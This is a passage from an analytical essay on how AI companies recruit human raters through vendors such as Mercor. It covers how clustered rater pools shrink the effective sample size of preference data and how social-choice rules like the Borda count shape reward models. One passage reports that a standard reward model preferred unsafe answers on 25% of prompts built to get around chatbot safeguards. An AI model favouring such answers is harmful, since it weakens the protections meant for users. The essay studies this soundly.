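AI companies now buy human data from vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Handshake AI and Mercor. Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment platform, has a network of more than five million experts, according to its chief executive in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Far fewer work at any one time. *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, gives Mercor's figure of about 30,000 professionals a week. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (Kelley, 2026), in The New York Times,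 also gives 30,000 and adds that Mercor pays them more than $4 million a day.

One Mercor project for Meta employed some 5,000 people at its peak, over a hundred times as many as worked on InstructGPT, according to Business Insider reporting summarized in Futurism's *Short Changed*. The Mercor workers could still form a single pool if they all had the same instructions and managers.

Vendors increasingly recruit by profession. There is little sign so far that this has spread Mercor's workforce across more countries, even though a vendor can find accountants in any country. The company says that 80% of the 30,000 contractors it hired in 2025 were based in the United States (Fortune, 2026), whereas only three of the 18 InstructGPT contractors who gave a nationality were American. Mercor's clients may want people who know American law and business.

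These contractors may judge conversations from users who live in other countries. Dzieza describes a Mercor contractor, under the pseudonym Katya, who assessed chatbot conversations on points such as tone. Many of the users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practicing their English. An American and a Vietnamese learner might well disagree about how blunt a correction should be.

The effect on education and class is harder to judge. Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 people with master's degrees, doctorates or college degrees, but the 2022 groups were already well educated. Dzieza reports that vendors also advertise for chefs, police sergeants and rental-counter clerks, so the range of occupations may have widened. But a chef who finds the listing, passes an interview with an AI and accepts monitoring software probably isn't a typical chef. Professional training could also produce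 a pool-specific preference, for instance if lawyers everywhere learn to favor heavily qualified answers.

Recruiting raters by profession also affects who judges which prompts. If only lawyers judge the legal prompts, their tastes are hard to separate from the effects of the subject, just as an office's tastes are when it judges all the Spanish prompts. This matters little when the question is whether a contract clause is valid, because the company needs a lawyer's judgment there, but it matters more when the question is how long the explanation should be.

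Rival AI companies also share vendors. In the first half of 2026, Mercor earned about 91% of its $614 million revenue from companies that build AI models, according to a financial document obtained by The Information (2026), and its main clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Foody writes that AI labs and Mercor's other business customers use the same network of experts. A preference common to Mercor's contractors could therefore end up in several competing chatbots, and comparing those chatbots would not reveal it. The Information reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor also hopes to win Chinese developers as clients, so the same preference could eventually reach Chinese chatbots.

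Dzieza's interviews with more than 30 workers also give some evidence about working conditions, the least certain of the four reasons why raters in a pool might judge alike. Nearly all the Mercor workers described projects whose demands grew while the time limits and pay shrank. These changes affect everyone on a project at once, as the strain hypothesis of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk requires. It is unknown whether they alter anyone's labels, but they did change how one retail specialist worked. Her job was to write requests that would defeat a chatbot, and her time limit fell from eight hours per task to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for help, which Mercor forbids.

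### Written grading criteria

Much of the new work is writing rubrics, lists of criteria that a good answer must meet. A rubric for a letter to a landlord might give three points for citing the right law and one point for fitting on a page. Dzieza describes a chain of workers in which some write rubrics, others check them, and others use them to grade a chatbot's answers.

A rubric should make raters agree more, whatever their backgrounds, and so reduce the between-rater variance. But the rubric's author influences every judgment made with it, for example by deciding that brevity deserves a point. Rubric authors are therefore another level of clustering, and with A authors the variance of a mean gains a term σ²author/A.

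Suppose 1,000 graders make 100,000 judgments with rubrics by 20 authors, with the work divided evenly. Differences between authors account for 5% of the variance, differences between graders for another 5%, and the residual for 90%. These shares are invented, and the example leaves out differences between vendors. The effective sample size is then:

n_eff = 1 / (0.05/20 + 0.05/1,000 + 0.90/100,000) ≈ 391

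Doubling the number of graders raises this to only 395, while doubling the number of authors raises it to 764. If a language model does the grading, the company can produce millions of judgments at little cost, but the same 20 people still set the grading standard.

But twenty authors may be far too few for a large project. Katya's first project at Mercor had several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. If they worked independently, it drew on more people's judgment than InstructGPT did with its 40 contractors. They probably weren't fully independent, because people on one project usually follow the same instructions, and other workers reviewed what they wrote. A strict reviewer who dislikes long answers could influence hundreds of rubrics.

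The clustering is also harmless where a rubric records facts, such as which law applies to a tenancy. It is a bigger concern with matters of taste, which vendors now also try to put into words. One advertisement that Dzieza found sought an expert in the humor of North American teenagers who could explain jokes in clear, logical language. If such an expert writes the rubric, the chatbot will learn what that person thinks teenagers find funny.

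### What companies disclose

Anthropic describes its raters in one short section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. It says that it "partners with data work platforms" whose workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior, and that it requires fair pay and safe working practices. It does not name the platforms or give the number of workers or their countries.

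*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) used ten questions to review the public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The documents mostly described the form of the feedback, such as a choice between two answers. They contained little about how the companies selected and trained raters, or how the raters' backgrounds might have influenced the data.

European law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form, but the form that Anthropic completed for Claude Opus 5 has no field for raters. Anthropic had to name its web crawler and give the months in which it collected pages. Preference data appears only as one of several kinds of text and image data. Anthropic wrote that its private datasets from third parties cover "diverse domains and content types". According to the form, data also comes from users who click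 a feedback button or allow training on their chats, and possibly from Anthropic's employees through their use of internal models. Neither group is a random sample of users.

Bai and colleagues argued in 2022 that companies should keep alignment data separate from commercial data and share it openly. Sharing would help with clustering only if the data included codes for each label's vendor, country and rater, a code for the author of any rubric, and a record of how the company assigned tasks. Public documents for current models do not provide these fields.

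An outsider can't calculate a design effect without knowing which raters belong to which pool. Kish's formula uses the size of each pool and ρ, and estimating ρ means comparing raters within a pool with raters in different pools. Suppose a company published two labels for every pair of answers, and the two labels matched 70% of the time. If any two raters agree 70% of the time, regardless of vendor, ρ is 0. But if half the pairs of answers were labeled by two raters from one vendor, who agreed 73% of the time, and the other half by raters from two vendors, who agreed 67% of the time, ρ would be (0.46 − 0.34) / 0.66, or about 0.18, by the calculation for the interpenetrated test. With 200 raters per vendor, the design effect is 1 in the first case and about 37 in the second, and the published labels could look the same.

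Vendor codes would settle this example because raters from different vendors judged the same pairs. They would be less useful for data like Anthropic's from 2022, in which raters chose between replies in their own conversations. Bai and colleagues had workers review each other's conversations for a time, but found that agreement depended heavily on how difficult the topic was. Even with codes, a dataset from three or four vendors would give only a rough estimate of ρ because it has so few clusters.

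The codes need not contain names. "Vendor A, rater 212" would be enough for most purposes, although adding a country and a rare profession might identify someone. But the companies may not always have the information themselves. Anthropic collected the data for its 2022 study of harmful answers anonymously, so its researchers could not examine whether the workers' demographics had affected the attacks.

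## An estimate of how much information is lost

No published study gives an effective sample size for a real preference dataset, because that would require knowing ρ for its rater pools. The estimates in this section are original calculations that apply the clustering formulas to variance shares measured in other kinds of ratings. Their accuracy depends on how closely those shares match the ones in preference data.

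### A thousand raters in five pools

Suppose a company hires 1,000 raters from five pools of 200, and each rater gives so many labels that random variation averages out, leaving only the rater's lasting tendencies. Then ρ is the share of the between-rater variance that lies between pools. Saakyan and colleagues measured this share for cultural zones rather than vendors, and the table shows the results of using their figures in Kish's formula. The last column gives the results for the same raters split into fifty pools of 20.

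| Dataset | Share between groups (ρ) | Effective raters, 5 pools | Effective raters, 50 pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREHate | 0.40% | 557 | 929 |
| PRISM | 1.42% | 261 | 788 |
| Average of all eight | 5.08% | 90 | 509 |
| CulturalFrames | 18.43% | 27 | 222 |

The highest and lowest shares are the least reliable, because both change a lot when the countries are grouped differently. Without CulturalFrames, the average share is 3.2%, which leaves about 136 effective raters in five pools. A round figure of 5% leaves 91 with five pools and 513 with fifty, and the rest of the calculations start from 5%.

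### A hundred thousand labels

Companies usually count labels rather than raters. Suppose each of the 1,000 raters gives 100 labels, lasting differences between raters account for 30% of the variance in labels, and 5% of that part lies between pools. Pools then account for 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% of the variance, raters within a pool for 28.5%, and the residual for 70%. The calculation holds the items fixed, so it concerns the average over one particular set of items and leaves out the uncertainty from choosing them. If we set the total variance to 1:

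Var(mean) = 0.015/5 + 0.285/1,000 + 0.7/100,000 = 0.003292

The effective sample size is 1/0.003292, or about 304 labels. If half the raters prefer each answer, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.16 points for 100,000 independent labels. With fifty pools, the variance falls to 0.000592 and the effective sample size rises to about 1,690.

The 304 labels and the 91 raters are the same amount of information in different units. One label from a new person reflects both that person's lasting tendency and the residual, with a total variance of 1. A well-measured rater contributes only the lasting tendency, with a variance of 0.3. One well-measured rater is therefore worth about 3.3 single labels, and 304 labels are worth about 91 raters (304 × 0.3).

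Part of the loss comes from asking the same raters repeatedly. If the pools did not differ, the variance would be 0.3/1,000 + 0.7/100,000, and the labels would be equivalent to about 3,260 independent ones. Asking 1,000 people 100 times each, instead of asking 100,000 people once each, therefore reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 31. Differences between pools reduce it by a further factor of 11, to 304. They also limit it to 5/0.015, or 333, so more labels and raters from the same five pools could add at most 29.

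The preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected has a similar shape. It has 3,603 annotators in five countries, with a median of 67 comparisons each, and all of them came through one labeling platform. Under the same variance assumptions, and ignoring the long tail of very active annotators, its value depends mostly on what it should represent:

- If the five countries are a sample from many countries, the data are worth about 324 independent labels.
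- If the platform is a sample of one from many platforms, they are worth about 66.
- If only these five countries matter, and each has the right weight, the countries are strata. The pool term disappears, and the data are worth about 12,000.

### What the company can still detect

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated how many independent judgments a company needs to tell which of two models people prefer. The preference margin δ is the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, with ties left out. For a test with a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting the margin:

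n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

The numbers 1.96 and 1.28 are the normal multipliers for the false alarm rate and 90% power. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of a small pilot, so δ is 0.06 and a reliable test needs about 731 judgments.

A company that treated its 100,000 labels as independent would expect to detect a margin of half a percentage point. If they are equivalent to only 304 independent labels, the smallest detectable margin is √(2.63/304), or about 9 points, so a model has to win roughly 59% of the time to be detected. Five pools can't reliably detect the 56% model's advantage even with unlimited labels, because that requires the equivalent of 731 independent labels, more than twice the maximum five pools can provide. Spreading the same 1,000 raters over 14 pools would be just enough, and spreading them over fifty would reduce the detectable margin to about 4 points.

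Even a detectable margin of 9 points is optimistic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent judgments "a first-order heuristic". Here, the heuristic ignores how poorly variation among pools can be estimated from only five of them. Anglin's correction for this roughly halves the effective sample size of 304, which raises the detectable margin to about 13 points.

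This loss matters more when the models are close. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 judgments on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Lee found a median margin of 32 points, which would take 26 independent judgments to detect. Five pools are more than enough to detect a margin that large. But a tenth of the pairs had margins of about 8 points or less, and on BigCodeArena, where people compare computer programs, 41% of the comparisons were within 10 points. Two successive versions of one chatbot may well be that close.

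Lee also considered the extreme case where all judgments are correlated and belong to a single cluster. A margin of 5 points needs 1,051 independent judgments. It needs 1,174 if ρ = 0.0001, and no number is enough if ρ = 0.001, because the effective sample size of one cluster can't exceed 1/0.001 = 1,000. Lee nevertheless concluded that correlation was negligible in the LMArena data, because clustering the standard errors by prompt barely changed them. That check has little bearing on rater pools, because it did not group judgments by rater. Visitors to the site also rarely reuse a prompt, so most clusters held a single judgment.

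Two small studies show that a conclusion can become uncertain once the analysis allows for differences between raters. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students read pairs of short stories by different models and chose the better one. GPT-5's stories won 60% of 140 votes against GPT-4o's. When the researchers resampled the story pairs but kept the same seven readers, GPT-5 came out ahead in 99.9% of the resamples. When they also allowed for differences between readers, the 95% interval for its win rate ran from 43% to 78%. All seven readers attended the same university, so even this interval doesn't account for differences between readers there and elsewhere.

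Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had three Bangla speakers rate eight models' emoji summaries of 290 sentences, for a total of 6,960 ratings. A conventional test on the raters' average scores found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. A test that treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population found none. Dropping one rater changed the winning model in two of the three cases. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters with the same number of sentences, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. Having only five pools limits the precision of the estimate in the same way.

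### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Assumption | Starting value | Alternatives | Effective labels (304 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of between-rater variance that lies between pools | 5% | 0.4% or 18.4% | 1,832 or 89 |
| Number of pools | 5 | 50 or 2 | 1,689 or 128 |
| Share of label variance that lies between raters | 30% | 10% or 50% | 906 or 182 |
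| Number of raters | 1,000 | 10,000 or 100 | 330 or 169 |
| Labels per rater | 100 | 1,000 or 10 | 304 or 298 |

The share between pools matters most, since varying it across its measured range changes the result by a factor of 20. The number of pools matters almost as much, but the company knows that number. The number of labels per rater is the easiest to increase but hardly matters.

The calculation also assumes pools of equal size. If one vendor supplied 600 of the raters and four others supplied 100 each, the estimate would fall from 304 to 159.

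The favorable values for both variance shares (0.4% and 10%) give about 5,300 effective labels, and the unfavorable ones (18.4% and 50%) give about 53. This hundredfold range makes 304 an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Even the favorable values leave only about 5% of the nominal 100,000 labels. With those values, reusing the same raters reduces precision slightly more than the pools do.

### Why pairwise labels may fare better

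The assumption that 30% of the variance lies between raters comes from ratings of one item at a time. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in language teaching, attributes 27% to 33% of the variance in its ratings to differences in how severe the raters were. Sadab and Sakhawat found that 29.1% of the random variation came from lasting differences between raters. Much of this variation is leniency, which cancels out when a rater compares two answers.

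Every rater in the emoji study scored every model on every sentence, so we can estimate how much of the variance in a comparison between two models would come from raters' lasting preferences. The difference between a rater's scores for two models on one sentence reflects a lasting tendency to favor one model over the other, plus noise. The published mean squares give a variance of (20.25 − 0.64)/290 ≈ 0.07 per model for that tendency and 0.64 for the noise. The tendency therefore accounts for about 10% of the variance in a comparison, a third of the original assumption.

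The students' choices between stories give nearly the same figure. Across the 18 models fitted to those votes, the median variance between readers was 0.38. If we add the standard logistic residual of 3.29, readers account for 0.38/3.67, or about 10%, of the total variance. The agreement is encouraging, given how different the tasks are, but it is based on only three raters in one study and seven in the other. In the individual story models, the readers' share ranged from 1% to 24%.

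If we use 10% instead of 30%, the 100,000 labels are equivalent to about 906 independent ones, and the detectable margin shrinks from 9 points to 5.4. For pairwise labels, an effective sample size of 900 is probably a better guess than 300.

The estimate still assumes that pools account for 5% of the lasting differences in preference, a figure taken from differences in leniency. Pools could differ more or less in what they prefer than in how strictly they grade. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, show that some group differences remain in comparisons. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two chatbots at once and pick a winner, then ranked 28 models separately for each group. On average, a model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 places for ethnicity and 1.5 for political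 affiliation. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

These shifts can't be converted into a value for ρ. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so a small change in a model's win rate could move it several places. But age had the largest effect, and the early rater groups at OpenAI and Google were much younger than the general population.

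### Why single items may fare worse

An average over many items hides disagreements like the one over the lynching tree conversation, where ρ was about 0.12. If five pools of 200 raters differed that much about one pair of answers, the 1,000 raters would provide only about as much information on that pair as 40 independent raters.

Whether this matters depends on what the company does with the labels. If the pools' disagreements are unrelated from item to item, they largely cancel in an overall win rate, and the estimate of 300 or 900 can still hold. But a reward model has to score particular answers. When a topic has only a few training pairs, the disagreements have little chance to cancel, and the model may learn the view of whichever pools labeled those pairs. Such topics may not be rare, judging by the culturally sensitive items that Saakyan and colleagues counted.

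If one chatbot consistently writes more than the other, a pool's taste for long answers affects even the overall win rate. Sadab and Sakhawat found that individual raters differ in tastes of this kind. One rater's ranking of the eight models had a correlation of 0.95 with how many emojis each model used, while another's had a correlation of −0.26. If whole pools differed like that, the share between pools would be far above 5% for any comparison between a terse model and a wordy one.

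### No direct measurement of ρ

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk still wrote in the September 30, 2026 version of their paper that nobody had directly measured the intraclass correlation among RLHF annotators. The story study, which appeared in November, measured how much individual readers differ in pairwise choices, but it could not measure differences between pools because its readers all came from one university.

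Petrova and colleagues came closer, with a statistical model that includes a parameter for how much each chatbot's appeal varies between demographic groups. They published the rank shifts but not the parameter's fitted values. They have released the data, so someone could calculate a ρ for age groups or political parties. A ρ for vendors would need different data, because every participant came through the recruitment platform Prolific.

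## What is lost when a few pools speak for everyone

An effective sample size measures how precisely labels estimate an average, but not whether the company has averaged the right people's opinions. Whose opinions are right to average depends on why the company asks raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, supply evidence about some fact, or hold authority, meaning their decision counts because of who they are. Companies rarely state which role they have in mind. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's contractors, who were told to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, could interpret this as asking them to apply company policy, their own opinion or their community's standards.

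The error from using raters from one region depends on whether they are meant to represent a chatbot's users or everyone its answers might affect. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a religious festival, and a company has 1,000 independent raters judge whether the joke is harmful. All the raters come from a region where 10% of people would call it harmful. In a second region, where most people celebrate the festival, 80% would. The second region has only 5% of the chatbot's users but 40% of the people its answers might affect. The company estimates that 10% of people object, with a standard error of about 1 point. Such disagreements between cultures may be fairly common, since about 10% of the items in the safety datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analyzed seemed unacceptable to only one cultural group.

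### Raters who stand in for the designers

If raters extend the designers' judgment, the target population is the designers. A rater should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any rater who doesn't. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this group because its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences".

Concerns about representation are misplaced under this role, according to Coyne, and a hiring test for agreement with the researchers makes sense. Suppose the company's policy allows jokes about festivals but not jokes that mock believers. If the designers would allow this joke, 1,000 like-minded raters who allow it are right, and opinion in the second region doesn't matter. The pool may still lean away from the designers' view, but this is the one kind of shared bias a company can easily measure, by having the designers label a few hundred items.

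The exception is a policy that refers to other people. If the designers want the chatbot to avoid whatever its users find harmful, Coyne's argument implies they should choose raters who can tell what users find harmful. Raters from the first region may be bad at judging this, and a test for agreement with the designers could miss the problem if the designers live there too.

Coyne thinks companies have a fairly strong claim to decide a chatbot's style, such as whether it sounds excited or neutral, because it is their product and their reputation. Leaving the decision to them also makes clear who is responsible for any harm. These reasons are weaker for decisions about jokes that may demean a religion, which affect people who have no connection with the company.

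### Shared mistakes and the jury theorem

Raters can supply evidence only if there is a fact for them to be right or wrong about. One such fact might be whether the joke repeats an old slander against the people who celebrate the festival. The usual argument for asking many people a question like this is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and voters err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time.

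Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or a noisy room. In a rater pool, the common cause could be shared guidelines or similar education.

Suppose a pool's background helps on 80% of items, where each rater is right 70% of the time, and misleads on the other 20%, where each is right only 20% of the time. On average, a rater is right 60% of the time. As the pool grows, its majority becomes almost always right on the items where the background helps and almost always wrong on the rest, so its overall accuracy approaches 80%.

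The correlation between two raters' correctness in this example is 0.04 / 0.24, or about 0.17, so by Kish's formula the pool can never be worth more than six independent raters. Yet its majority can become as accurate as that of about 17 independent raters. Suppose instead that the background helps on half the items, where raters are right 80% of the time, and misleads on the other half, where they are right 40% of the time. The average is still 60% and the correlation still 0.17, but a large pool's majority is now right only half the time. The effective sample size therefore doesn't determine how often a majority is right, and *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes more generally that the same pairwise correlations can go with very different majority accuracies.

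Correlations are still useful for comparing accounts of why voters agree. In one common model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability, much as raters might follow a team leader. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) translates that influence into covariances and correlation coefficients.

Adding pools can improve accuracy even when adding raters to the existing pools would not. If five large pools are each misled on 20% of items, independently of each other, their majority is right about 94% of the time. With fifty such pools, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. Adding pools helps this much only if different things mislead different pools.

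Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much accuracy a panel of AI judges loses when its members make similar mistakes. Nine models released in 2024 and 2025 judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were scored against the label that most of 100 people had chosen. The panel's majority vote was correct 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Giving more weight to the accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 points, because the judges' mistakes were too similar.

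Ten human labels on the same kinds of task were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. That estimate treats all the people as interchangeable, so it doesn't measure differences between pools.

### When a narrow pool is better evidence

In the joke case, suppose only people in the second region recognize the slander. A thousand raters from the first region would then be confidently wrong. A proportional sample of everyone affected may not do much better, since those who recognize the slander would be outnumbered. The company would learn more from twenty people in the second region, and it should listen to their explanations instead of counting their votes.

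Questions of fact can therefore call for a pool that deliberately doesn't match the population. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position may be best placed to see certain harms, and concludes that diversity matters more here than proportional representation. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, add that developers rarely recruit people for their lived experience, although it can be a form of expertise. A rater whose label is far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but the average itself may reflect prejudice.

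Formal expertise can also justify a narrow pool. If three pharmacists are each right about a dosage 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right 97% of the time. Matching them would take about 90 laypeople who are each right 60% of the time and also make independent mistakes. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) supports the general idea by showing that the majority in an arbitrary sequence of independent voters will almost surely not approach certainty of being right as the group grows, unless the voting rule gives suitable extra weight to competent people. But the pharmacists' advantage shrinks if they all learned from the same outdated textbook. A pool can safely be limited to experts, but it still needs members who learned from different sources.

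### Evidence about what people think

Raters' answers can also be evidence of opinion, as in a poll. Coyne thinks this fits questions of offensiveness, where the company is trying to learn a community's standards. The company then needs either a representative sample or people who are unusually good at judging what others think. It also has to decide whose opinion it wants to know.

| Group whose opinion the label should represent | Share who call the joke harmful |
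|---|---|
| People in the raters' region | 10% |
| The chatbot's users | 13.5% |
| Everyone affected | 38% |
| People in the second region | 80% |

The raters' estimate is 3.5 points too low for the chatbot's users and 28 points too low for everyone affected. An estimate from a perfect random sample of users would still be 24.5 points too low for everyone affected. Users are a sensible target population for many features, such as the length of an answer, but a poor one for a joke that people will share, because it can hurt people who have never used a chatbot.

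In the first three rows most people don't object, so a majority vote would give the label "harmless" each time and hide the error. Coyne therefore recommends that developers record the share of people who object when the labels are meant to represent a community's opinion. Coyne also treats agreement between raters as a poor test of quality, since two careful raters may disagree because they belong to different parts of the community.

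### Authority and an equal say

Some disputes have no correct answer that reasonable people could be expected to agree on. Raters may have the authority to decide these disputes as members of what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". A single contractor does not have this authority. For Coyne, the group must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the designers most likely have to agree to be bound by its decisions.

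Under this role, clustering takes away the second region's say, and a more precise estimate does not return it. An election office that could predict a district's votes perfectly would still have to let the district vote. Similarly, if the company could predict everyone's vote perfectly, it would know that 62% of the people affected do not object, and it might allow the joke on that basis. Including the second region in the vote would have produced the same result. The prediction would be faultless as evidence, but the company would still have made the decision without the people it affects most.

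A rater panel may not represent everyone even if everyone had the same chance of being asked. A company could choose one region by lottery, with odds proportional to population, and hire all its raters there. Everyone would have had an equal chance, but people elsewhere would have little reason to accept the panel as their representatives.

The evidence and authority roles also call for different ways of counting raters who think alike. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) mentions that developers might give some raters less weight because others influence them. This is reasonable if the votes are evidence, since five colleagues who repeat one opinion provide little more evidence than one of them would. It is much harder to defend if the votes carry authority, because people in a close-knit region should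 not lose votes for agreeing with each other.

A panel needs more than representative membership to be legitimate. If the company can discard any result it dislikes, or removes panel members who disagree with its labels, the panel only extends the designers' judgment. Coyne warns that a company could then blame the panel for harm that remains the company's responsibility.

The panel also has to know what it is deciding. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. They were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the relevant features. Likewise, people who call a joke harmful may not want it banned, so a company can't assume that harmfulness labels are votes for a ban.

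Some popular preferences should not be followed even if a legitimate panel expresses them. Suppose most people in a region call any friendly mention of a minority religion harmful. A perfectly representative panel would pass this prejudice on to the chatbot. Coyne argues that a panel's discretion has limits, and that its decision must still express a reasonable view of harmfulness. I expect the company would decide what counts as reasonable, so part of the judgment would stay with the designers.

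Expertise is a weaker reason to use a narrow pool here than on questions of fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people may judge better than others, but argues that we can't identify them beyond reasonable doubt and that people excluded from a decision could rightly object. People in the second region know best whether the joke repeats a slander, but that doesn't entitle them to decide alone whether anyone else may hear it.

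### How pooled preferences turn into a Borda count

Suppose the company now recruits from both regions. Standard training still combines the labels without regard to who gave them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who gave it. They proved that a reward model trained this way ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others.

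The reason is fairly simple. Assume unlimited data, a score for each answer that training can set freely, and equally frequent comparisons of all pairs. The best-fitting scores then satisfy, for every answer y:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ P(y ≻ y′)

Both sums run over all the other answers y′. The left side totals the win rates the model predicts for y, and the right side totals the win rates raters produced. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any opponent, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

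The Borda count can pick one answer even when most people prefer another. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options. Only six rank the Borda winner first, and 13 prefer one of the other options to it.

The same thing can happen with the festival joke. Suppose the chatbot could also tell a milder joke or refuse. People who don't object prefer the original joke, then the milder one, then a refusal. People who object prefer the milder joke, then a refusal, then the original. Among everyone affected, 62% don't object, so the original joke beats each alternative 62% of the time. The milder joke beats the original 38% of the time and a refusal 100% of the time, for an average of 69%. The milder joke therefore ranks first, although 62% prefer the original.

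That may well be the right result. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that a Borda count favors compromises that few people strongly oppose, at the risk of blandness. But the compromise reflects only the people whose labels are in the data. With raters from the first region alone, the original joke averages 90% and the milder one 55%, so the original ranks first. Clustering changes which joke the reward model scores higher, even though a majority vote between the two would choose the original in either case.

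Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which also removes the compromise. Halpern and colleagues show that this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. The original joke wins both of its contests, so it ranks first even when both regions are fully represented.

A Borda count also depends on which answers are available. Suppose the language model writes nine versions of the refusal instead of one, and people rank each version where they ranked the original. Among raters from the first region, the joke still averages 90%, but the milder joke rises to (0.1 + 9) / 10, or 91%, and takes first place even though no one has changed their mind. Language models produce many such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbors, though someone has to define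 what counts as close.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its mostly high-income customers. The majority prefers not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot stops mentioning them. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and costs everyone else 1 point. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, yet a response that includes it loses 80% of comparisons.

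Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also caution against simply following the people with the most extreme preferences. Asking people how strongly they feel would not fully solve the problem, because they could exaggerate. A Borda count already gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

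A reward model can at least show where its raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, and tested them on HH-RLHF, which mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred the unsafe answer on 25% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. One of the new models, judging each answer by the low end of its range, did so on 13%. But this method can detect only disagreements present in the labels, so if every rater comes from the first region, the joke will look uncontroversial.

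### Proposals for choosing whose feedback counts

Conitzer and colleagues propose borrowing from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. They start with the stakeholder population, everyone the system will affect. A company that can't ask all of these people could select a representative panel, as governments do for citizens' assemblies. The panel that Sana and colleagues drew from PRISM was a small experiment of this kind. Stakeholders could instead elect their raters, or delegate their say to someone they trust, who could delegate it further.

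In the joke case, an assembly would reserve about 40% of its seats for the second region, even if few people there look for rating work. Elections and delegation would let believers choose someone who knows the history of the slander, which partly answers the objection about expertise. But few people may vote in an election for chatbot raters, and those who do will have selected themselves, much as the respondents to the vaccine surveys did.

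Companies could also state explicitly how they combine opinions. In one proposal from Conitzer and colleagues, several people rank the answers to each prompt, and a chosen voting rule combines their rankings into one. In another, a model learns how people with different characteristics rate answers, then predicts the ratings of a representative population. This model could make better use of a few raters from the second region. However, its predictions would depend on those few people, and under the authority role a predicted vote does not replace a real one.

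Halpern and colleagues describe later work on how many comparisons to ask of each rater. If each rater makes only one, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between two strong and opposite preferences. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different types of rater and how common each type is. To use this result, the company would have to record which comparisons came from the same person.

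Other proposals change how the chatbot handles disagreement. A maximal lottery chooses answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other mixture would win more than half the comparisons against it. This helps when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It doesn't help the second region here, because the original joke beats both alternatives, so the lottery would always choose it. A company could instead train several reward models that together reproduce the population's disagreements, then draw one at random for each request. In this example, the chatbot would tell the original joke 62% of the time, which limits the majority's control but leaves each user's answer to chance.

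Finally, each region could have its own chatbot, trained on feedback from its own people. Conitzer and colleagues see the appeal of this when disagreement is strong, but warn that it might divide people unnecessarily. It also wouldn't stop someone in the first region from posting the joke where people in the second will read it.

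## Stratified recruitment and weighting as remedies

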